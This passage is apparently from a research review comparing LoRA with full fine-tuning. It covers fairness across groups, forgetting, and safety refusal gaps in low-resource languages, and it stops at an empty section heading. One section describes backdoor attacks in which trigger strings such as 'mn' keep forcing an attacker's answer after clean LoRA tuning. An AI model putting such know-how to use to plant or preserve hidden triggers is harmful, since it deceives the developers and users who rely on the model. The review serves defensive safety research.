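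The pattern held on real data too. A model for chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not its tuning data included any, but a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if it had trained on none of them. Neither the base model's performance on a group nor the group's share of the pretraining data consistently predicted whether more data from that group would help.

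In the experiments by Das and colleagues, the groups were the labels the model had to tell apart, so removing examples of one label was likely to matter. A model that only classifies texts as hateful or not may represent attacks on different religions similarly. This explanation is informal because the theorem compares groups within one label, so it doesn't cover groups that are themselves labels. Neither team measured how distinctly its models represented the groups.

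Alloula and colleagues also found that the effect of a group's share of the training data was up to ten times stronger when they trained the whole network than when they trained only the output layer. Training more weights therefore made the models depend more on having examples from each group, the opposite of what one would expect from the concern about LoRA. However, training only an output layer is much more restrictive than LoRA. When the researchers used parameter-efficient tuning on two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of X-ray view improved results by about three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race made little difference.

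### Other comparisons with full fine-tuning

Later in 2024, Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues compared the methods on three image models in *FairLoRA* and also found no systematic disadvantage for LoRA. They tuned the training settings for each method and ran most experiments with three seeds. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the model must tell land birds from water birds when the background can be misleading. The gap in the table is the largest difference between backgrounds in the share of birds the model recognises correctly.

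| Model | Overall accuracy, LoRA | Overall accuracy, full fine-tuning | Gap, LoRA | Gap, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.8% | 92.3% | 43.9 points | 46.6 points |
| DINO | 89.3% | 83.1% | 31.6 points | 52.9 points |
| ViT | 91.8% | 90.0% | 28.1 points | 37.6 points |

LoRA had the smaller gap on all three models, but the difference on CLIP was well within the variation between seeds. LoRA's largest advantage was on DINO, where its overall accuracy was also much better, so that advantage may show only that full fine-tuning had gone badly. On photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions, the two methods did about equally well on the hardest class with CLIP and ViT, and LoRA did better with DINO.

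Sukumaran and colleagues found no steady relationship between rank and fairness either. Performance dropped in many experiments at ranks below 4, so they ran most experiments at ranks from 8 to 128. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the lowest ranks, where a capacity limit would be most likely to appear.

Results in speech recognition are more mixed. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) tuned a model on five minutes of children's speech in each language. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA lowered the share of words the model got wrong in Afrikaans from 47.4% to 41.1%, but raised it in isiXhosa from 80.4% to 88.7%. This widened the gap between the languages from 33.0 to 47.6 percentage points.

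The concern about LoRA predicts this kind of result. One possible reason for it is that the model needed only a small adjustment for Afrikaans, where LoRA's limits helped prevent overfitting, but had much more to learn in isiXhosa. The comparison covers only two languages, and neither version was usable in isiXhosa. It also concerns learning to recognise a language, whereas safety tuning usually relies on the model already understanding the request.

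The result was the opposite for accents. *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning made a model worse on accents missing from the training data, while LoRA significantly improved recognition of those accents, except for Hindi. A survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), reports that adapters with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters have performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning for people with accents or atypical speech.

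Some studies, including Kolluri and colleagues' study of speech recognition, find wider gaps after LoRA but don't compare it with full fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a large Mistral model that had to identify the gender of members of the European Parliament. After LoRA tuning, its score for women fell from 44.9 to 32.1 out of 100, while its score for men rose from 72.8 to 75.3. Full fine-tuning on the same data might have widened the gap just as much.

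### Safety lost and gained through ordinary tuning

Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA with IA³, prompt tuning and P-tuning, a variant of prompt tuning in which a small trained network produces the added vectors. They tuned Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on ordinary conversations. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and another model judged whether each answer was safe.

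The researchers were not trying to teach safety in any of these experiments. Llama and Qwen had already been trained for safety, and Gemma's developers had considered safety when they chose its tuning data, so for these three models the study mainly measures how much safety ordinary tuning removed. Mistral had no safety-specific tuning and initially gave safe answers to only 55% of the requests, compared with 84 to 94% for the others. It became safer under LoRA and IA³ as a side effect of training on helpful conversations.

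Across the study, LoRA and IA³ generally preserved or slightly improved safety, while prompt tuning and P-tuning more often reduced it. The researchers also tested three of the adapters at different sizes. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of safe answers compared with the untuned models.

| Method | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
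| LoRA (rank 4, 8 or 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning (20, 50 or 100 vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-tuning (20, 50 or 100 vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The differences between LoRA ranks weren't statistically significant. Much of LoRA's average gain probably came from Mistral, which had the most room to improve. The results for prompt tuning and P-tuning show that findings about LoRA don't automatically apply to other parameter-efficient methods.

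Safety also changed unevenly across topics. On average, it fell the most on requests for sexual content and for material about child abuse, which were among the requests the untuned models handled most safely. Answers about malware became safer. P-tuning reduced safety in all 11 categories, while LoRA and IA³ each improved it in six. Each category had only 30 requests, so a single answer changes a model's score by 3.3 points. The study didn't measure how common each topic was in the training data, so we can't attribute these differences to rarity.

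IA³ was the most stable method, possibly because it learned very little. In one set of runs with a low learning rate, its average changes in accuracy and bias on questions about social groups all rounded to zero. The researchers used the same learning rates for all four methods, even though IA³ trains far fewer parameters than LoRA. A method that hardly changes a model will preserve its existing refusals but would be poor at teaching it new ones.

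## What happens on inputs the tuning data do not cover?

No safety dataset covers every language, dialect and topic. On inputs unlike anything in the data, tuning that changes a model very little will tend to leave its earlier behaviour in place. If the data contain no Tamil, for example, this helps if the model already refused harmful requests in Tamil and hurts if it answered them.

LoRA usually changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on programming and mathematics, searching for the best learning rate for each method. After training on programming questions and answers, the model solved about 36% of test problems with a rank-16 adapter, 42% with a rank-64 adapter, and about 50% with either a rank-256 adapter or full fine-tuning. The researchers measured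 forgetting with three unrelated tests of common sense and school science, on which the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% and the rank-64 model 50.9%.

Part of this is unsurprising, because a model that learns less has less opportunity to forget. But in programming, the rank-256 adapter learned as well as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. In mathematics, an adapter of the same rank forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning gave the better balance of learning and forgetting.

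A small update can still affect answers far from its training data, as Feng and colleagues found at rank 1.

### Equal scores, different weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* whether LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning when both methods learn a task equally well. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six text classification tasks. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy, but the fully fine-tuned models were worse than the LoRA models at predicting a sample of RoBERTa's original training text.

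The two methods had also changed the weights differently. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest directions (singular vectors) that each weight matrix already had. LoRA added strong new ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if:

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

The xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix, and ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, y doesn't closely resemble any direction the matrix had before. Llama 2 models had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

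These new directions caused much of LoRA's forgetting. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, the researchers reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse.

LoRA's advantage depended on the training settings. At high learning rates, it produced more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning, but task accuracy did not reflect this. Fixing α, the constant that scales the update, at 8 instead of at twice the rank also increased forgetting while leaving task accuracy about the same. Two safety adapters of the same rank could therefore refuse equally often in English and behave differently in Tamil. This is only a possibility, because Shuttleworth and colleagues measured general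 language ability, not refusals.

LoRA also did worse when training continued on new tasks. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. A model might lose refusals in the same way if a developer merges a safety adapter into it and then merges several more for other purposes. Keeping the adapters separate should avoid this.

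Later results are mixed too. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA still substantially reduced performance in the model's original domain, and that penalising certain weight changes recovered about four percentage points. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than full fine-tuning in one test and less in another.

### Rare classes in image models

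The best evidence that light tuning helps with rare inputs comes from image recognition. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to datasets in which some classes have far more training images than others. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each, and Places-LT has 365 classes with 5 to 4,980. Head classes have more than 100 images, medium classes 20 to 100, and tail classes fewer than 20. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

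| Method | ImageNet-LT head | ImageNet-LT medium | ImageNet-LT tail | Places-LT head | Places-LT medium | Places-LT tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| LoRA | 79.6 | 76.2 | 71.7 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Small arbitrary set of weights | 80.9 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 51.1 |

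Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on head classes, but on ImageNet-LT it left tail accuracy 14 points below that of the untuned model. LoRA improved accuracy in every group. On ImageNet-LT, the accuracy gap between head and tail classes was 28.4 points after full fine-tuning and 7.9 after LoRA. LoRA's gap was 20.5 points smaller, the opposite of what the concern about LoRA predicts. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, reran the experiments with corrected code and again found higher tail accuracy after LoRA (73.9%) than after full fine-tuning (51.9%).

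Shi and colleagues trace the damage to a mismatch between training and test images. To keep the model from favouring common classes, they used a loss that adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training. This correction works only if the model represents a class's training images and its new images in the same way. In general, the training score for class j should be:

zⱼ + log P(j) + log ζ(j)

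Here zⱼ is the model's score for the class and P(j) is the class's share of the training data. The last term involves ζ(j), the probability of an image's features among the class's training images divided by their probability among its test images. If the two distributions match, ζ(j) is 1 and the term disappears.

Full fine-tuning broke this condition for rare classes. It separated the classes well, but within a rare class, the training images no longer had the same spread as new images. The frequency correction does not account for that mismatch, so training underestimates the loss on rare classes and biases the model toward the others. Overfitting is probably part of the cause, since a network with millions of adjustable weights can easily learn the peculiarities of ten photographs.

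Staying close to the original weights may matter more than low rank. Low rank doesn't seem to be what helped, because training a small, arbitrary set of ordinary weights worked at least as well as LoRA. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) fully fine-tuned several CLIP models on smaller, more balanced subsets of the data, averaged their weights and then retrained the final classifier. On one dataset, the averaged model was about a third as far from the original weights as an ordinary fully fine-tuned model. Its accuracy on the rarer classes was 75.2%, compared with 67.7% for full fine-tuning and 73.9% for parameter-efficient tuning.

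Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also varied the share of rare classes in a dataset with 100 classes. Parameter-efficient tuning did best when most classes were rare, and full fine-tuning did best when most were common. On average, parameter-efficient tuning was 6.2 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on rare classes and 2.7 points less accurate on common ones.

It is unclear how much of this applies to refusals. CLIP already classified 68% of the tail images in ImageNet-LT correctly, so there was useful behaviour to preserve. A pretrained language model has almost no refusals to preserve, although a chat model with earlier safety training has some. Each rare class in these datasets also has its own label, whereas a harmful request should get the same response in any dialect.

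Light tuning also needed adjustments to perform well on rare classes. With an ordinary loss and a randomly initialised classifier, Shi and colleagues' preferred light method scored 84.7% on head classes and 33.7% on tail classes. Correcting the loss for class frequency raised tail accuracy to 61.7%, and starting the classifier from CLIP's representation of the class names raised it to 71.5%. Safety tuning normally has no comparable correction for rare dialects or languages.

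### Planted behaviour that survives clean training

Light tuning can also preserve unwanted behaviour. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains a model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a rare trigger appears in the input. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) examined what happens when a developer tunes such a model on clean data. The triggers were the meaningless string "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The models classified film reviews (SST-2) and product reviews (CR) as positive or negative, or judged whether sentences were grammatical (CoLA).

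The table shows how often "mn" still produced the attacker's answer after clean training. Its figures for ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning come from an earlier study, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024).

| Model | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, full | CR, LoRA | CR, full | CoLA, LoRA | CoLA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.7% | 77.6% | 92.6% | 43.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
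| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 13.8% | 99.9% | 46.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Llama | 100% | 33.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor nearly always survived LoRA. Full fine-tuning often weakened it, but not on CoLA or for Llama on product reviews. The sentence trigger gave similar results, with success rates of 84 to 100% after LoRA and 9 to 100% after full fine-tuning.

Ordinary tests would have missed the difference, because on film reviews without a trigger, RoBERTa was 95.7% accurate after LoRA and 95.4% accurate after full fine-tuning. Of all the comparisons between the two methods, this one is closest to the pattern suspected in safety tuning, where performance is nearly equal on common inputs but very different on rare ones.

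Luong and Chen argue that the main cause is the strength and direction of LoRA's updates, not their low rank. Clean data contain no examples of the trigger, so training can't target the backdoor directly. The update can still override it by pushing strongly enough towards the correct answer. For a linear classifier, they prove that this happens if the scale applied to the update is greater than:

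s* = (b / e) · (σ₀ / σ₁)

The largest singular values of the original weights and of the update are σ₀ and σ₁. The number b measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's answer, and e, which must be positive, measures how much more the update supports the correct answer than it responds to the trigger. If b and e are equal and σ₀ is 50 times σ₁, any scale above 50 would be enough to override the backdoor.

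In the models the researchers examined, the LoRA updates were much weaker than the original weights in every layer. When the researchers multiplied a trained update by increasingly large factors, the backdoor kept working up to a point and then failed abruptly. A factor of 128 also made the model less accurate on ordinary sentences.

They then modified LoRA to make the update stronger and less similar to the original weights. On the two review tasks, the modified method reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5 and 17% for every model and both triggers, with little loss of accuracy. On CoLA, the success rate was still as high as 75%. The method worked at a range of low ranks, so a low-rank update can override a backdoor, at least on some tasks. But they didn't vary the rank of ordinary LoRA, so its low rank may still contribute to the problem.

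They suggest that LoRA's updates are weak because the backdoored models can already do the task fairly well, which leaves little to learn. This part of their explanation fits the Llama model less well than some others. Before clean training, Llama classified only 51% of film reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, and its backdoor still survived LoRA completely.

A harmful request in a rare dialect resembles a trigger because the tuning data don't include the right response to either. But failures on the dialect request should be easier to correct. Attackers train the model to react to the trigger, and "mn" shares no meaning with the clean examples. A request for bomb-making instructions means the same thing in any dialect, so a model that has learned to refuse it in standard English has some basis for refusing it elsewhere.

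### Harmless tuning in nine languages

Tuning on harmless data can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the effect can differ by language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to tune six chat models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. They repeated the training with translations of the same examples in nine languages. They then gave the models the 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language of the tuning data. The table shows the share of requests that three of the models answered before and after tuning.

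| Model | Tuning language | Requests in English | Requests in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
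| Qwen3, 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma became much less safe in English, Portuguese and Hindi. Llama became less safe in English and Portuguese but answered fewer harmful requests in Hindi. Qwen also answered fewer harmful requests, but it complied with fewer harmless ones too, so it was probably losing ability in general.

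The four-billion-parameter Gemma model had one of the sharpest relative increases, answering four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after tuning in Portuguese. Its compliance with harmful English requests generally fell after tuning in other languages, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

Hawkins and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether LoRA makes these changes in compliance larger or smaller. A weaker LoRA setting, with a quarter of the scale, also changed compliance considerably. At that setting, the one-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 42.5% of harmful requests in Portuguese and 43.3% in Hindi.

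In the one-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the tuning language tended to rise more for high-resource languages. The other four models showed no significant relationship between the rise in compliance and a language's resources. The increases therefore weren't concentrated in languages with little text online. Some of the increase may reflect the models writing more clearly after tuning, since SORRY-Bench counts garbled answers as refusals.

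Translation errors make the low-resource results less reliable. Reviewers found that 17% of the sampled Irish tuning examples were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The researchers translated the models' answers back into English before scoring them, which preserved the meaning in only 74% of the Irish and Tagalog answers they checked, compared with more than 90% in the other languages.

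How much tuning changed a model internally was a poor predictor of how much its refusals changed. The researchers computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each model's activations and measured how far tuning moved it. In five of the six models, tuning in English moved this direction the furthest, yet compliance with English requests often stayed closest to its original level. The smallest movements came with the largest increases in compliance in the two Llama models, but small movements came with more refusals in the four-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models.

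## Why do models refuse less often in low-resource languages?

Chat models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages that they would refuse in English. A model may fail to detect that such a request is harmful, or its activations may carry a signal of harm that is too weak to trigger a refusal. The difference matters for LoRA because a small update might be enough to strengthen an existing signal.

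Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the refusal gap across 23 languages and looked for its cause inside three instruction-tuned models. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages had more than 1%, medium-resource languages had 0.1 to 1%, and low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, machine-translated from English, and used another model to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

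| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Qwen refused harmful prompts 57 points less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The gap was 51 points for Llama and 24 for Gemma. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so whether it refused depended little on whether the prompt was harmful.

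A low refusal rate here doesn't mean the model gave useful help with everything else, because the judge counted garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, the opposite of the rule Xie and colleagues used. Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, but some of its other answers may have been nonsense. On a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen scored 26 to 28% in the four low-resource languages the test covers, barely above guessing. Gemma did no better, at 23 to 29%, yet it refused far more harmful prompts. Poor knowledge of a language, at least as this test measures it, therefore can't explain why Qwen refused so much less than Gemma.

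The amount of text online doesn't fully explain the gap either. Llama refused 92.7% of harmful prompts in English but 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 50.5% in Korean. The Japanese and Korean figures depend heavily on the judge, since both rose to about 95% with one alternative judge that Aziz and colleagues tried.

### A harm signal that survives where refusal fails

To look for a signal of harm, Aziz and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token of every prompt. They then took the difference between two averages, as in the earlier work on the refusal direction, and scaled it to length 1:

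v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Here μ_H is the average for harmful prompts and μ_N is the average for harmless ones, so v, the harmfulness direction, points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. The harmfulness score of a prompt x is s(x) = h(x) · v, where h(x) is the prompt's activation vector. A higher score means the prompt lies further in the harmfulness direction.

The researchers computed v from only the ten high-resource languages. They chose the layer where removing v reduced refusal the most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). This reduction shows that the models' refusals depend on v, which an accurate classifier alone would not show.

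They then tested the score on languages that had not been used to compute it. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results were far above chance. Some languages had a high AUC but a refusal rate below 25%.

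High AUC and low refusal can occur together because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful English prompts score between 8 and 12, harmless ones score between 0 and 4, and the model refuses anything above 6. In another language, harmful prompts score between 3 and 5 and harmless ones between −1 and 1. Every harmful prompt in that language still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, but the model refuses none of the harmful prompts.

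The numbers in this example are invented, but the real scores differed in the same direction. In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. Adding v to Qwen's activations made it refuse more often in low-resource languages, but reaching the highest refusal rate took more of v than in high-resource languages. So the later steps that turn a strong signal into a refusal seem to work in low-resource languages too, at least for many prompts.

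This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. If harmful prompts score lower while harmless ones score about the same, the gap between the two groups shrinks, which means the model represents harm more weakly as well as failing to act on it. An AUC of 0.85 means that in 15% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmless prompt scores higher. The harmless prompts are also general instructions from a separate dataset, Alpaca, so they probably differ from the harmful ones in topic and style, and the score may partly reflect those differences.

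### How much 32 examples can repair

If the scores have mainly shifted, a few examples in the new language should be enough to find a better threshold. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples per language often improved classification, especially for Qwen and Llama. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction in the target language.

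They then built a classifier to control the model's refusals. It reduces each prompt's activations to ten numbers, using directions from the ten high-resource languages, and applies logistic regression to them. The method adds v to the activations at one layer if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and removes v if it labels the prompt harmless. The model's weights stay the same. The researchers tried this with high-resource data alone and with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The table shows average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages, with harmful prompts first and harmless ones second.

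| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 32 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% / 13.5% | 55.1% / 16.4% | 62.7% / 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% / 10.1% | 84.3% / 8.7% | 90.8% / 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% / 5.9% | 24.3% / 5.2% | 48.0% / 6.5% |

With refusal rates in high-resource languages as a rough target, the full method closed about 85% of the gap for Gemma, 60% for Qwen and 30% for Llama. Sixty-four examples are probably too few to teach a model what harm is in a new language, so much of the information it needed must already have been in its activations.

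The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled as harmless 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still didn't refuse. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of such prompts correctly, but adding v had not produced a refusal. Amharic was the most extreme case: the classifier recognised 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only about a third. A better threshold can't fix failures on prompts the classifier already labels correctly. Qwen may write Amharic too poorly to produce a recognisable refusal.

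The classifier also worked on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related regional languages that native speakers wrote or edited. Given one harmful and one harmless example per language, the best Gemma classifier averaged about 90% accuracy across the two classes. This makes it less likely that the classifier had only learned quirks of machine translation. But the harmless prompts were still general instructions, so differences in topic may have helped here too.

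A classifier's ability to detect harm from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses the same information. But the experiment suggests that a repair on the output side requires a change along a single direction at a single layer, which even a rank-1 update can make.

### Is harm weakly represented after all?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the same three models and attributed the lower refusal rates to weak representation. They created the multilingual prompts that Aziz and colleagues later extended, computed refusal directions in several languages by the same subtraction of averages, and found the directions nearly parallel. Gemma answered 58% of harmful Yoruba prompts, but only 28% when they added a refusal direction computed from English. The models therefore don't need a separate refusal mechanism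 for each language.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

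| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. But Llama's score is higher in Yoruba than in German, although it answered 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is poorly separated from the harmless prompts.

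The silhouette score also uses distances across the whole activation vector, including thousands of dimensions that may be unrelated to refusal. The AUC that Aziz and colleagues report uses only the direction that affects refusal, so it is the more relevant measure here. Wang and colleagues caution that they examined the layer where refusal is triggered, and that a model may identify harm earlier and in a different form.

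Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker result for four African languages. They computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in English (r_en) and in each target language (r_ℓ), then measured how much of the English difference reappeared:

retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

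A share of 100% would mean harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative share means the harmful prompts are, on average, on the wrong side of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for directly translated prompts.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
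| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Native speakers also rewrote the prompts to fit local culture, and the results were similar. Only Swahili in Llama kept more than a tenth of the English signal.

A small retained share is compatible with a high AUC, because harmful and harmless prompts can have similar average scores and still overlap very little. A negative share is much harder to reconcile with a high AUC, yet two studies reported these results for Amharic on Llama and Qwen models of similar size. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful Amharic prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction, which makes the share negative. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts usually scored higher along theirs, which makes the AUC high.

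The methods differ in ways that could explain this. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and compared all models at layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose a layer for each model. They chose layer 10 for Llama, so layer 16 may be a poor choice for that model. They chose layer 15 for Qwen, so the choice of layer explains less there. The two studies also used different prompts, and a direction computed as a difference between averages depends on which harmless prompts supply the baseline.

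Oppong and colleagues also believe that the models encode harm without connecting it to refusal. Their main evidence is that the translated and culturally adapted prompts differed from harmless prompts in almost the same way, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But the two versions share a language, a topic and a harmless baseline, so the similarities would probably be high even if the model did not encode harm. A fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request is better evidence, since the model had clearly interpreted the request correctly.

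They describe their evidence as correlational and warn that tokenization may distort it, particularly in Amharic, whose words the models split into many small pieces. Aziz and colleagues have the stronger case because they changed the signal and measured the effect on refusal. Their results suggest that a weakened signal is the main reason Gemma refuses less often and part of the reason Qwen and Llama do. Neither study shows why the signal is weaker.

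### Uneven pretraining and unreliable reward models

An older explanation concerns the training data. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to at most 2% of malicious prompts in high-resource languages and 25 to 38% in low-resource ones, not counting irrelevant answers. To find when such a gap appears, they compared versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. For their own training, they translated the same safety data into five high-resource and five low-resource languages.

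| Llama 2 version | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Supervised tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

The original model answered most harmful requests in every language, so its refusal rates couldn't differ much between languages, even if it handled some languages better than others. The gap appeared during safety tuning, which helped more in high-resource languages even with the same amount of safety data in each language. Shen and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause is probably the shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages.

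Further pretraining on multilingual text made Llama 2 somewhat safer after the same supervised tuning, but this result doesn't show that it made safety more even across languages. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them was still 13.2 points.

Reward models are another possible cause, because reinforcement learning relies on them to identify good answers. The reward model that Shen and colleagues trained scored the better of two answers higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. Guessing would give 50%. A developer using such a model would reward low-resource answers almost at random.

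This can explain why reinforcement learning failed to help in low-resource languages, but not why the gap existed, because supervised tuning uses no reward model and left a slightly larger gap. Reinforcement learning also undid some of the earlier improvement in high-resource languages, so the reward model seems to have been poor in general.

Later work has relied heavily on these figures. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 safety studies and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They argue that uneven pretraining leaves reward models unable to judge low-resource text, which makes later safety tuning "structurally ineffective". But they note that the near-chance accuracy comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs independent replication. They also say their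 argument would fail if a reward model trained only on high-resource data judged low-resource languages equally well.

The partial repairs by Aziz and colleagues also suggest that "structurally ineffective" is too strong, at least for Gemma. Their method brought refusal in low-resource languages close to the high-resource level without additional pretraining or a reward model. Uneven pretraining could still explain why the harm signal is weaker in those languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven pretraining as a cause, along with a shortage of preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of safety representations. These causes can all operate at once.

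### What this means for LoRA

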